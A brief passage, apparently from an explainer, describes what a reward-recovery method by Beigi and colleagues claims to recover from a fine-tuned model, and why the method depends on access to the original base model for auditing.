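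Beigi and colleagues claim to recover a reward that explains how fine-tuning changed the model, not the exact training reward. Their method needs samples from the model before fine-tuning, and companies often don't release that model. An auditor who substituted a different base model would reintroduce the wrong-prior error.
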